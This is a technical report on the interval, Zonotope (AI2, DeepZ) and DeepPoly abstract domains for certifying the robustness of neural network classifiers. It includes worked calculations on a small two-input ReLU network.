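# Zonotope and DeepPoly abstract domains for certifying neural networks

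## Certifying a network, and what interval bounds lose

Neural network certification is the task of proving that a network gives the intended output for every input in a given set, not just the inputs tested. Zonotope and DeepPoly are two abstract domains for this task, which are families of shapes that enclose every value the network's neurons can take for those inputs. Both represent how neurons depend on one another. The simpler interval domain records only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses these dependencies, and this loss alone prevents it from proving many true properties.

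A neural network, as considered here, is a sequence of arithmetic steps on real numbers, and each step computes the value of one neuron. An affine layer computes each neuron as a weighted sum of earlier neurons plus a constant, the bias. An activation function then acts on each neuron separately. The usual one in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined by ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A classifier has one output neuron per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output. The network has no loops, so one can write it as a program with one assignment per neuron.

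Most work on certification concerns robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Trained networks often lack this property. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, mentions that light vandalism on a stop sign can cause an autonomous vehicle to miss the sign. A precise statement of robustness needs an input region and margins. The *input region* is the set of inputs that the proof has to cover, usually all images whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a radius ε. A *margin* is the output of the correct class minus the output of another class. The network is robust on the region if every margin has a positive lower bound there. With ten classes, each image has nine margins, and each image needs its own proof.

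Running the network on every input in the region is infeasible. If pixels are real numbers, the region holds infinitely many images. Even if each pixel can take only two values, a 784-pixel picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 2^784 possible versions, a number of 237 digits, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues allowed only the 84 brightest pixels of a digit to become brighter, and counted more than 10^1154 different images in 64-bit arithmetic. Testing only the extreme images, with every pixel at one end of its range, can miss the lowest output. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, which is 1 at both ends of [-1, 1] but 0 in the middle.

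A proof method is *sound* if it never leaves out a value that the network can take, so whatever it proves is true. It is *complete* if it can in principle settle every query with a proof or a counterexample from the region. Complete methods exist for ReLU networks because each ReLU has only two modes, passing its input on or outputting 0. Once every ReLU's mode is fixed, the network is a single affine function, and its lowest value is easy to find. But k ReLUs allow up to 2^k combinations of modes. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, note that the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete method gives up the guarantee of an answer in exchange for speed. It returns "proved" or "unknown", and it can return "unknown" even when the network is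 perfectly robust.

Intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly, in their basic form, are all sound and incomplete. They are instances of abstract interpretation, a framework that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving properties of computer programs and that Gehr and colleagues applied to convolutional image classifiers in 2018. The analysis runs the network once on a whole set of inputs instead of a single input. A computer cannot represent arbitrary sets of points, so the analysis uses only sets of some convenient shape. An *abstract domain* is a family of such shapes, and each member is an *abstract element*. For each operation in the network, the domain needs an *abstract transformer*, a rule that maps the abstract element before the operation to one after it.

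The abstract element a encloses a set of points, written γ(a). A transformer T for an operation f is sound if, for every a and every point x in γ(a), the result f(x) lies in γ(T(a)). Composing sound transformers gives a sound transformer, so proving soundness for the whole network takes only one small proof per kind of operation. A sound transformer may still enclose extra points that no input produces. These points reduce precision and can by themselves make the computed lower bound of a margin negative.

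### The interval domain

The interval domain, often called Box, stores two numbers for each neuron, its *concrete bounds* l and u. The neuron's value lies between these bounds for every input in the region. The abstract element for several neurons together is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

The rule for an affine layer uses the worst case for each term. The lower bound of a weighted sum is computed with l for every neuron with a positive weight and u for every neuron with a negative weight, plus the bias. The upper bound swaps l and u. If x lies in [0, 1] and y in [2, 5], then 3x − 2y + 1 lies between 0 − 10 + 1 = −9 and 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

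ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the interval rule applies it to each endpoint, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A ReLU is stable if l ≥ 0, in which case the output equals the input, or if u ≤ 0, in which case the output is always 0. An *unstable ReLU* has l < 0 < u, so its graph bends inside the range and no single linear function describes the output. The interval rule is the same in every case, but zonotopes and DeepPoly handle affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly and have to approximate unstable ones.

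Both interval rules return the exact range of a single neuron when they are applied once to quantities that vary independently. The bounds can become loose in later layers, where several quantities depend on the same input. For example, x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [-2, 2] when x is in [-1, 1]. The rule subtracts the upper end of the second operand from the lower end of the first to get the lower bound, −1 − 1 = −2, and does the reverse to get the upper bound, 1 − (−1) = 2. It treats the two occurrences of x as independent quantities with the same range.

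Interval analysis can lose precision because it ignores relationships between variables. This is called the dependency problem, and it arises in networks as easily as in formulas. Albarghouthi gives an example with two neurons, one that computes −x and one that adds the result to x. For x in [0, 1], the output is always 0, but interval analysis returns [-1, 1]. He calls the interval domain non-relational because each of its constraints mentions a single variable. The smallest box containing the diagonal line of points (x, x), with x between 0 and 1, is therefore the full unit square. Making each rule as tight as possible does not guarantee the tightest overall analysis. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues state more generally that the composition of two best transformers may not be the best transformer for the composition.

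If the inputs are correlated, a box can be too loose to prove a true property even before the first layer. Gehr and colleagues take the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and ask whether 2x1 − x2 is at least −2 on all of them. It is, since the values are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the points has x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3], and the affine rule gives a lower bound of 0 − 3 = −3. That value comes from the corner (0, 3), which is in the box but is not one of the four points. A zonotope around the same points gives a lower bound of exactly −2, which proves the property.

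### A network small enough to analyse by hand

The DeepPoly paper contains a network with two inputs and whole-number weights, which Singh and colleagues chose for ease of reading; trained weights look more like 0.031. One can think of the input as an image with two pixels, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [-1, 1]. Written as a program, with the affine step and the ReLU of each neuron on separate lines, the network is:

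- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2
- x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4)
- x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6
- x9 = ReLU(x7) and x10 = ReLU(x8)
- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10

The property to prove is that output x11 is greater than output x12 for every input in the region, so the margin x11 − x12 must always be positive. We can check this for a single input by direct calculation. For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.2, the first layer gives 0.3 and 0.7, which the ReLUs leave unchanged. The next layer gives x7 = 1 and x8 = −0.4, and the ReLUs keep the 1 and replace −0.4 with 0. The outputs are then x11 = 2 and x12 = 0, so the margin is 2.

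Interval analysis first bounds x3 between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2. The difference x4 has the same bounds. Both ReLUs are unstable, so x5 and x6 each lie in [0, 2]. Adding these intervals gives [0, 4] for x7, and subtracting them gives [-2, 2] for x8. The ReLU on x7 is stable because its lower bound is 0, so x9 also lies in [0, 4]. The ReLU on x8 is unstable and gives [0, 2] for x10. Then x11 is at least 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, while x12 lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting the largest x12 from the smallest x11 gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, and subtracting the smallest x12 from the largest x11 gives an upper bound of 7.

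Bounds of [-1, 7] on the margin don't certify the network, because they include negative values. They also don't show a violation, since a margin of −1 would require x10 to be 0 in one output and 2 in the other for the same input, which is impossible.

How loose the interval bounds are depends on the size of the region. If x1 and x2 range over [-r, r] instead, the same steps give x11 at least 1 and x12 at most 2r, so the margin is at least 1 − 2r. Intervals therefore prove the property when r is below 1/2, but fail on the full square. Because intervals take little computation, many verifiers run them first and, as Singh and colleagues report in the monograph, keep the more demanding analyses for the queries that remain open. Training can also shape a network so that intervals prove far more about it.

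### The exact ranges

With only two inputs, we can calculate the exact range of x7 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) by checking the signs of the two sums. If both are positive, x7 equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, x7 equals that sum, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, x7 is 0. The input (1, 1) gives 2 and the input (−1, 0) gives 0, so the exact range of x7 is [0, 2], half as wide as the interval result. A complete method can split on the modes of the ReLUs in the same way, but this example needs only four cases.

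Since x7 is never negative, x9 = x7. The margin is therefore (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x7 + 1. Its exact range is [1, 3], so the network comfortably satisfies the property.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7, x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x10, x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
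| margin x11 − x12 | [-1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The interval analysis lost two facts. First, x10 contributes the same amount to both outputs, x11 and x12, so it cancels in their difference. Second, x5 and x6 cannot both be large. For x5 to reach 2, both inputs must be 1, which makes x4 and x6 equal 0. In general, x5 + x6 is at most 2, so the possible pairs (x5, x6) fill a triangle. The box around this triangle also contains the corner (2, 2), which gives the bound of 4 on x7. The analysis already loses information one step earlier, where the pairs (x3, x4) fill a diamond with half the area of its enclosing box.

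Of the two omissions, only the failure to cancel x10 prevents the proof. An analysis that used the limit on x5 + x6 but still bounded the two outputs separately would find x11 in [1, 5] and x12 in [0, 2]. Both ranges are exact, but together they only place the margin in [-1, 5]. So no method that computes a range for each output and then compares the ranges can prove this property, however tight its ranges are. An analysis that cancelled x10 but kept the loose bound of 4 on x7 would place the margin, x9 + 1, in [1, 5] and prove the property.

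Plain intervals can give this second result if we rewrite the network first. Subtracting the formula for x12 from the formula for x11 before the analysis makes the last layer compute the margin directly, with weight 0 on x10. This works because x10 enters both outputs through the same affine layer. It does not help with x5 and x6, which both depend on x1 and x2, because two ReLUs separate them from those inputs, so we cannot merge the weights.

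The loose bound on x7 is harmless for this property, but a loose bound could matter in a deeper network. If the next step subtracted 3 from x7 and applied a ReLU, the exact range before that ReLU would be [-3, -1], so the ReLU would be stable and always output 0. The interval bounds would be [-3, 1], which would make the ReLU look unstable and allow outputs up to 1, and this error would carry into every later layer.

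Such errors can grow quickly when the sum-and-difference step, which occurs twice in the network, is repeated. Suppose there are no ReLUs, and each step replaces a pair of numbers by its sum and its difference, starting with a and b in [-1, 1]. Interval bounds double at each step and reach [-1024, 1024] after ten steps. The exact range is [-32, 32], because every two steps only double the original numbers, since (a + b) + (a − b) is 2a and (a + b) − (a − b) is 2b. After twenty steps the intervals are too wide by a factor of 1024. An analysis that keeps a and b as symbols and substitutes their ranges only at the end accounts for all of these cancellations.

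## Zonotopes: neurons written in shared noise symbols

The Zonotope domain keeps the inputs as symbols throughout the analysis and substitutes numbers only when it needs a bound. It writes each neuron as an *affine form*, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of *noise symbols*:

x = c + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + ... + am·em

Each noise symbol e1, e2, ... is an unknown number between −1 and 1, while the centre c and the coefficients a1, ..., am are known. The domain represents correlation between neurons by letting them share symbols, so changing the value of one symbol changes every neuron that contains it.

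The analysis first writes each input between l and u as (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·e, where e is a noise symbol. A pixel between 0.2 and 0.4, for example, becomes 0.3 + 0.1e1. Inputs that vary independently each need their own symbol, so if all 784 pixels of a digit do, the input region needs 784 symbols. Inputs that vary together can share one. If a stronger lamp brightens every pixel by the same unknown amount, one symbol describes the whole region, which is a line segment in the space of images. The smallest box around that segment also contains images in which one pixel gets brighter while its neighbour gets darker. Gehr and colleagues point out that zonotopes capture both boxes and lines exactly.

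To find the range of an affine form, one sets each symbol to whichever end of [-1, 1] pushes the value furthest. The bounds are therefore the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients:

l = c − (|a1| + ... + |am|) and u = c + (|a1| + ... + |am|)

The form 1 + 0.5e1 − 2e2, for example, has the range [-1.5, 3.5].

For several neurons, the centres form a vector c and the coefficients form a matrix E, the *generator matrix*, with one row per neuron and one column per symbol. A *zonotope* is the set of all points c + Ee, where the symbols in the vector e take every combination of values between −1 and 1. Each column of E represents a line segment, and the zonotope is the sum of these segments. In the plane, two segments in different directions give a parallelogram, and three give a hexagon. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) note in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network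 Verification* that a box is a zonotope with a diagonal generator matrix. Each neuron in a box has its own symbol, so no two neurons are correlated.

An affine layer with weight matrix W and bias b maps a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix E to one with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WE. The result is exact, because the new zonotope contains the images of the points in the old one and no others. The expression x − x gives 0, since the coefficients of x cancel. Affine forms also give the exact range after any number of repeated sum-and-difference steps, whereas interval bounds doubled at every step.

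Partial cancellation also helps. Gehr and colleagues enclose the four points of the earlier example in the zonotope

x1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 and x2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3

In 2x1 − x2, the centres cancel and the shared symbol e1 has coefficient 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The result is 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3, which has range [−2, 2]. The lower bound of −2 is tighter than the −3 from intervals because no single value of e1 gives both the smallest x1 and the largest x2.

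A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. If c + Ee belongs to it, then so does c − Ee, because reversing the sign of every symbol gives another permitted combination. A triangle is therefore not a zonotope. In the plane, every centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope, but in higher dimensions each face must be symmetric too, which excludes the octahedron because its faces are triangles. The set of possible values after a ReLU is usually asymmetric, because the ReLU maps negative inputs to 0 and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In the example network, the possible pairs (x5, x6) fill a triangle, so any zonotope that contains them must also contain pairs that cannot occur.

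### From computer graphics to image classifiers

Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993 for computer graphics. Goubault and Putot later developed an abstract domain from it for analysing numerical programs. *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2009) describes an implementation for APRON, an open-source library of abstract domains. The industrial program analyser FLUCTUAT used a version that also covered rounding errors (Goubault and Putot, 2009).

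Taylor1+ already used a technique that neural network analyses would later rely on, replacing nonlinear terms with fresh noise symbols. Addition and subtraction of affine forms are exact, but the product of two affine forms is generally not affine. For instance, (1 + e1)(2 + e2) equals 2 + 2e1 + e2 + e1e2. Taylor1+ keeps the linear part and replaces e1e2, which lies in [-1, 1], with a fresh noise symbol. This step is sound because the fresh symbol covers every value e1e2 can take, but it loses information because the new form doesn't record how that symbol depends on e1 and e2.

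Ghorbal and colleagues tested the zonotope domain Taylor1+ on digital filters, small programs that repeatedly combine new inputs with their own earlier outputs. The output of one industrial filter provably stays within [-0.20, 1.20]. Interval analysis gave no finite bounds for it, and neither did octagons, which constrain pairs of variables. An analysis with general polyhedra had not finished after 24 hours. Taylor1+ returned the loose but finite bounds [-3.81, 4.81] in half a second.

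AI2 brought zonotopes to neural networks in 2018. It treats affine layers as above and handles ReLU with a generic method for programs that contain cases, rather than a special rule. The method splits the abstract element, analyses each case, and merges the results. Gehr and colleagues demonstrate the method on a single layer with outputs y1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2) and y2 = ReLU(x2), starting from the zonotope around their four points.

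The input of the first ReLU, 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3, can have either sign, so AI2 makes two copies of the zonotope. It narrows e2 to [0, 1] in the first copy, for inputs of at least 0, and to [-1, 0] in the second, for negative inputs. Both copies are approximations, since a straight cut through a zonotope usually leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope. AI2 then leaves the first copy unchanged and sets the first neuron to 0 in the second. An operation called a join finds one zonotope that contains both copies. Here the first copy already contains the second, so the result is the first copy. The second ReLU changes nothing because its input, 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3, is at least 1.

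This is enough to prove that y2 is never smaller than y1. The difference y2 − y1 is 2 − e2 + e3, and with e2 in [0, 1] its lowest value is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but the form for y1 has the range [-1, 2]. Gehr and colleagues note that their analysis could not prove y1 ≥ 0 from this zonotope.

The join is usually less favourable than in this example. Ghorbal and colleagues give a case in which a variable x is 3 + e1 + 2e2 in the first branch and 1 − 2e1 + e2 in the second, while another variable w is e1 + e2 in both. Their join gives x = 2 + e2 + 3e′, where e′ is a new symbol. This form has range [-2, 6], the union of the branches' ranges [0, 6] and [-2, 4]. The symbol e1 has disappeared from x because its two coefficients had opposite signs. The difference x − w lay in [2, 4] in the first branch and [-2, 4] in the second, but its range after the join is [-2,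 6].

AI2 processes a layer one neuron at a time, and each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative requires another split and another join of the whole zonotope. To lose less precision, AI2 can postpone joins and carry a set of up to N zonotopes through the network, with N as high as 128 in its tests. When the set grows too large, it merges two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have nearby centres. This proved more properties than a single zonotope did, but required analysing up to N shapes in each layer.

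### DeepZ's rule for ReLU

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They describe AI2's treatment of ReLU as imprecise and slow because of the join. DeepZ replaces the split and the join with a direct formula that computes an affine form for the output y = ReLU(x) and leaves the forms of all other neurons unchanged.

The rule computes the bounds l and u from the affine form of x. If l > 0, the output has the same form as x. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both results are exact. If the ReLU is unstable (l ≤ 0 < u), the new form is λx plus an error term, where λ is a slope between 0 and 1. The λx term keeps x's noise symbols and scales their coefficients by λ, so the output stays correlated with every neuron that shares those symbols. The error term must cover the difference between ReLU(x) and λx.

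For negative x, that difference is −λx, which falls from −λl at x = l to 0 at x = 0. For positive x, it is (1 − λ)x, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)u at x = u. The difference therefore ranges from 0 to the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. So the graph of the ReLU lies between the line y = λx and a parallel line above it, which form a parallelogram with vertical sides at l and u.

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound rule. Singh and colleagues choose the slope for which the parallelogram has the smallest area. The area is the vertical distance between the lines times the width u − l, which gives two formulas:

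- A1(λ) = (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), for λ from 0 to u/(u − l)
- A2(λ) = λ·(−l)·(u − l), for λ from u/(u − l) to 1

A1 falls as λ grows and A2 rises, so the minimum lies where the two cases meet, at λ = u/(u − l). At this slope the upper line passes through both (l, 0) and (u, u), which makes it the chord of the ReLU graph. The vertical distance between the lines is −ul/(u − l). If μ is half of that distance, the output's affine form is

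y = λx + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

Here e_new is a fresh noise symbol. Setting it to −1 gives the lower line, and 1 gives the upper line. For every actual input, some value of e_new between −1 and 1 makes the equation true, so the rule is sound.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the slope λ and μ are both 0.5. The parallelogram has an area of 4, compared with 8 for λ = 0 or λ = 1. In general, the smallest area is −ul. The smallest convex set around the graph, known as the triangle relaxation, has corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and an area of −ul/2. A zonotope has to cover twice that area because it can't be a triangle.

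The work for each neuron is proportional to the number of noise symbols, and the rule applies to each neuron in a layer independently. But each unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so the affine forms get longer with depth. Singh and colleagues found DeepZ faster and more precise than AI2 in tests on a small MNIST network.

In their theorem, "optimal" means only that this parallelogram, which relates one neuron's input to its output, has the smallest area. They mention that one could instead minimise the volume of the whole output zonotope, but this would take too much computation and would no longer work neuron by neuron. Neither criterion takes into account the margin that the analysis eventually has to bound.

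### Sigmoid and tanh

DeepZ also covers the sigmoid and tanh, which AI2 did not support. Both are smooth S-shaped functions: they always increase, with a slope that first grows and then shrinks. On an interval [l, u], the smallest slope of such a function f is therefore at one of the two ends. DeepZ uses this smallest slope,

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

where f′ is the derivative of f. It then encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ, the lower one through (l, f(l)) and the upper one through (u, f(u)).

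These lines are valid bounds because f rises at least as fast as a line of slope λ everywhere on the interval. The difference f(x) − λx never decreases, so it is smallest at l and largest at u. The resulting affine form is

y = λx + μ1 + μ2·e_new

with μ1 = (f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))/2 and μ2 = (f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))/2.

For the sigmoid on [-2, 2], the slope at both ends is about 0.105, and the form is roughly 0.5 + 0.105x + 0.171e_new. Its range is [0.119, 0.881], which is also the sigmoid's exact range on that interval. The ranges match in general because Singh and colleagues consider only parallelograms whose lowest and highest points are f(l) and f(u), and choose the one with the smallest area. The same requirement for ReLU would force a slope of 0, since the line y = λx drops below 0 for negative x at any other slope. DeepZ's ReLU rule instead allows a wider output range than the exact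 one to keep more of the correlation with x.

### The example network

The calculation below, done by hand in exact arithmetic for this report, applies DeepZ's rules to the example network from the DeepPoly paper. The inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, each in [-1, 1].

The first affine layer gives x3 = e1 + e2 and x4 = e1 − e2, both with the range [-2, 2]. Both ReLUs are unstable, with slope 0.5 and μ = 0.5, so each adds a fresh symbol:

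- x5 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5e3
- x6 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.5e4

In the sum x7 = x5 + x6, the e2 terms cancel, leaving x7 = 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4, which has the range [-1, 3]. In the difference x8 = x5 − x6, the centres and the e1 terms cancel, leaving x8 = e2 + 0.5e3 − 0.5e4, which has the range [-2, 2].

Both of these neurons feed ReLUs that the analysis treats as unstable. For x7, with l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 3/4 and μ is 3/8:

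x9 = 0.75·x7 + 0.375 + 0.375e5 = 1.125 + 0.75e1 + 0.375e3 + 0.375e4 + 0.375e5

For x8 the slope and μ are again 0.5, so x10 = 0.5 + 0.5e2 + 0.25e3 − 0.25e4 + 0.5e6. The last layer computes x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10. When we subtract the two outputs, every term that comes from x10 cancels, and the margin is

x11 − x12 = 2.125 + 0.75e1 + 0.375e3 + 0.375e4 + 0.375e5

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1.875, so the margin lies in [0.25, 4]. The lower bound is positive, which proves the property on the full input square.

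| Quantity | Zonotope bounds | Interval bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [-1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [-1, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x9 | [-0.75, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10, x12 | [-1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [-0.25, 5.5] | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| margin x11 − x12 | [0.25, 4] | [-1, 7] | [1, 3] |

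The proof depends on subtracting the affine forms before computing a range. If we compared the separate ranges of x11 and x12 instead, the lower bound on the margin would be −0.25 − 2 = −2.25, which is worse than the −1 from plain intervals. The zonotope's lower bounds for x5, x6, x7, x9, x10 and x11 are all worse than the interval bounds. Its advantage for this property comes entirely from the symbols that the neurons share.

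If both inputs range over [-r, r], the noise terms and μ values grow in proportion to r, while the slopes stay the same. The lower bound on the margin is then 1 − 0.75r, so DeepZ proves the property for every r below 4/3, compared with 1/2 for intervals. The property actually holds for every r, because the margin x7 + 1 is never below 1.

### Negative values after a ReLU

The zonotope contains points with x7 = −1, even though x7 is the sum of two ReLU outputs and plain intervals already give x7 ≥ 0. These points come from the lower edge of the parallelogram, y = λx, which is below 0 wherever x is negative. DeepZ's bounds for the output of an unstable ReLU are therefore always [λl, u], where λl < 0.

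x7 equals −1 only if e1, e3 and e4 are all −1, but no input produces this combination. In the real network, solving x5's equation for e3 gives e3 = |x3| − 1, and likewise e4 = |x4| − 1. So e3 and e4 are both −1 only if x3 and x4 are both 0, which means x1 = 0. But e1 = −1 means x1 = −1. The affine forms don't contain the equations that link e3 and e4 to the inputs, so the analysis has to treat the symbols as independent.

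The pairs (x5, x6) fill a triangle of area 2. The interval box around it is a square of area 4, and the zonotope is an octagon of area 7. Although the zonotope is larger than the box, it gives a better upper bound on x5 + x6 (3 instead of 4) because it excludes the corner (2, 2).

Neither the box nor the octagon contains the other, so their intersection is smaller than either. It is the square with the corner at (2, 2) cut off, a pentagon of area 3.5. A pentagon can't be symmetric about a centre, so it isn't a zonotope, and the analysis can't carry it to the next layer as it is. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot observed in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) that the intersection of two zonotopes isn't always a zonotope, and that there isn't always a best zonotope that encloses it. Their solution stores a zonotope together with an element of another domain, such as intervals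 or polyhedra.

### When a tighter bound loses the proof

The verifier can use the interval result with less computation by keeping the zonotope and improving only the bounds l and u in the ReLU rule. In the example network, intervals give x7 ≥ 0 and the zonotope gives x7 ≤ 3. Together they give [0, 3], so the ReLU on x7 is stable and the verifier can set x9 = x7, which is correct for every actual input and adds no fresh symbol.

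Unfortunately, it makes the final bound worse. The margin becomes

x9 + 1 = 2 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4,

which has the range [0, 4]. The lower bound has dropped from 0.25 to 0, and the proof is lost, since the property requires a margin above 0.

This happens because changing l does not remove any points from the zonotope, so the form for x7 still has values down to −1. DeepZ's original slope of 0.75 maps x7 = −1 to values of x9 no lower than −0.75, while copying x7, which is a slope of 1, maps it to −1. The new rule is exact for x7 ≥ 0 but worse on the impossible points below 0, and these points determine the lower bound on the margin.

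Intermediate values of l show the same effect. With u = 3, the lower bound on the margin is 1 − λ, where λ = 3/(3 − l), so raising l from −1 to −0.5 lowers the bound from 0.25 to about 0.14. By contrast, tightening u from 3 to its exact value, 2, while keeping l = −1 reduces the slope λ to 2/3 and raises the bound to about 0.33.

Choosing a slope of 0 for this one ReLU gives an even better result. The parallelogram becomes a rectangle between 0 and 3, so x9 = 1.5 + 1.5e5, and the margin lies in [1, 4]. The lower bound is exact, although the rectangle has an area of 12 and DeepZ's parallelogram has an area of only 3. The margin here grows with x9, so its lower bound depends only on the lower edge of the shape. The upper edge would matter instead for a property that needs an upper bound on x9. Minimizing the area is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the later layers, but it does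 not guarantee the best bound for a particular query.

Each of these analyses remains sound because it encloses every value the network can take, so a verifier can run several and keep the highest lower bound. It can also store an interval for each neuron alongside its affine form. If the last layer computes the margin as x9 + 1, the interval bound x9 ≥ 0 gives a margin of at least 1, even if the zonotope includes negative values of x9.

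Existing tools differ in whether they intersect zonotopes with intervals. The DeepZ paper takes l and u from the affine form alone and describes no intersection. RefineZono extends DeepZ and is part of *ERAN*, a public collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* explains that RefineZono gets tighter neuron bounds from outside the zonotope domain by refining DeepZ's results with linear programming and with mixed-integer programming, a slower method that can represent each ReLU exactly. If these bounds simply replace l and u in the slope formula, the effect in the example network can occur in RefineZono too.

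Jordan and colleagues combine zonotopes with boxes in a way that avoids this effect. They prove that if a zonotope is not wholly inside a given box, one can construct a ReLU rule whose output covers the ReLU of every point in the intersection and is strictly smaller than DeepZ's output. Since the new zonotope lies inside DeepZ's, no linear function, and hence no margin, can get a worse bound at that step. Copying x7 in the example network produces a zonotope that does not lie inside DeepZ's, because it contains the point x7 = x9 = −1, which DeepZ's parallelogram excludes.

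In practice, the gain depends on how tight the boxes are. Jordan and colleagues describe the improvement from ordinary interval boxes as very minor, but they got more from boxes tightened by a separate optimisation method. On a fully connected MNIST network, the tightened boxes raised the lower bound by 3.5 after the first phase of their algorithm and by about 1.2 after the last, so later optimisation made up for much of the difference.

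PyRAT, a verifier from CEA, the French research organisation where Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot developed Taylor1+, offers intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) reports that the tool can combine these domains and that it came second in the 2024 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. PyRAT also offers zonotopes with inequality constraints on the noise symbols. In the example network, the constraint 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4 ≥ 0 would remove exactly the points with negative x7. Copying x7 to x9 would then give a margin of at least 1.

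## DeepPoly: one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it has to allow negative values after an unstable ReLU. DeepPoly does not have this restriction, because each neuron's lower and upper bounds may have different slopes. It writes both bounds as linear expressions in earlier neurons instead of noise symbols. Singh and colleagues published the domain in January 2019. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as one of the most widely used abstract interpretation certifiers.

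### The abstract element

DeepPoly numbers the neurons x1, ..., xn in the order in which the network computes them. As in the example program, the affine step and the ReLU count as separate neurons. For each neuron xi, the abstract element stores:

- a lower *linear bound* Li, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of neurons with a smaller index than i
- an upper linear bound Ui of the same form
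- two numbers li and ui, the concrete bounds

Because a linear bound refers only to earlier neurons, one can always trace it back to the inputs. An input pixel's linear bounds are constants, such as −1 and 1.

The element encloses every point that satisfies all the linear bounds:

γ(a) = { (x1, ..., xn) : Li ≤ xi ≤ Ui for every i }

This definition does not include the concrete bounds, but they must satisfy the invariant that every point in γ(a) has li ≤ xi ≤ ui for every i. The ReLU rule can therefore use l and u directly, without first computing the range of its input.

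In 1978, Cousot and Halbwachs introduced a domain for program analysis based on general polyhedra, which are sets described by linear inequalities. That domain does not limit the number of inequalities, which can grow exponentially during an analysis. DeepPoly uses exactly two inequalities per neuron, so a network with n neurons needs at most 2n.

A DeepPoly element captures the correlation between two neurons in the same layer indirectly, through their references to common earlier neurons. In the example network, the ReLU rule gives x5 ≤ 0.5x3 + 1 and x6 ≤ 0.5x4 + 1, while x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2. Adding the two bounds and substituting for x3 and x4 gives x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 2, because x2 cancels. The sum is therefore at most 3, although each neuron can reach 2. With the lower bounds x5 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ 0, the possible pairs (x5, x6) form a square with one corner cut off, which is the pentagon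 of area 3.5 that no zonotope can represent.

### The ReLU rule

Let y = ReLU(x), where x has concrete bounds l and u. If l ≥ 0, DeepPoly sets both linear bounds of y to x, and if u ≤ 0, it sets both to 0. Both cases are exact. For an unstable ReLU, the bounds are

λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), where the lower slope λ is either 0 or 1.

The upper bound is the chord of the ReLU graph, the same line as the upper edge of DeepZ's parallelogram. The lower bound no longer has to be parallel to it. With slope λ = 0, the region between the two lines is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u), whose area is u(u − l)/2. With λ = 1, the corners are (l, l), (l, 0) and (u, u), and the area is −l(u − l)/2. DeepPoly minimizes the area by setting λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise.

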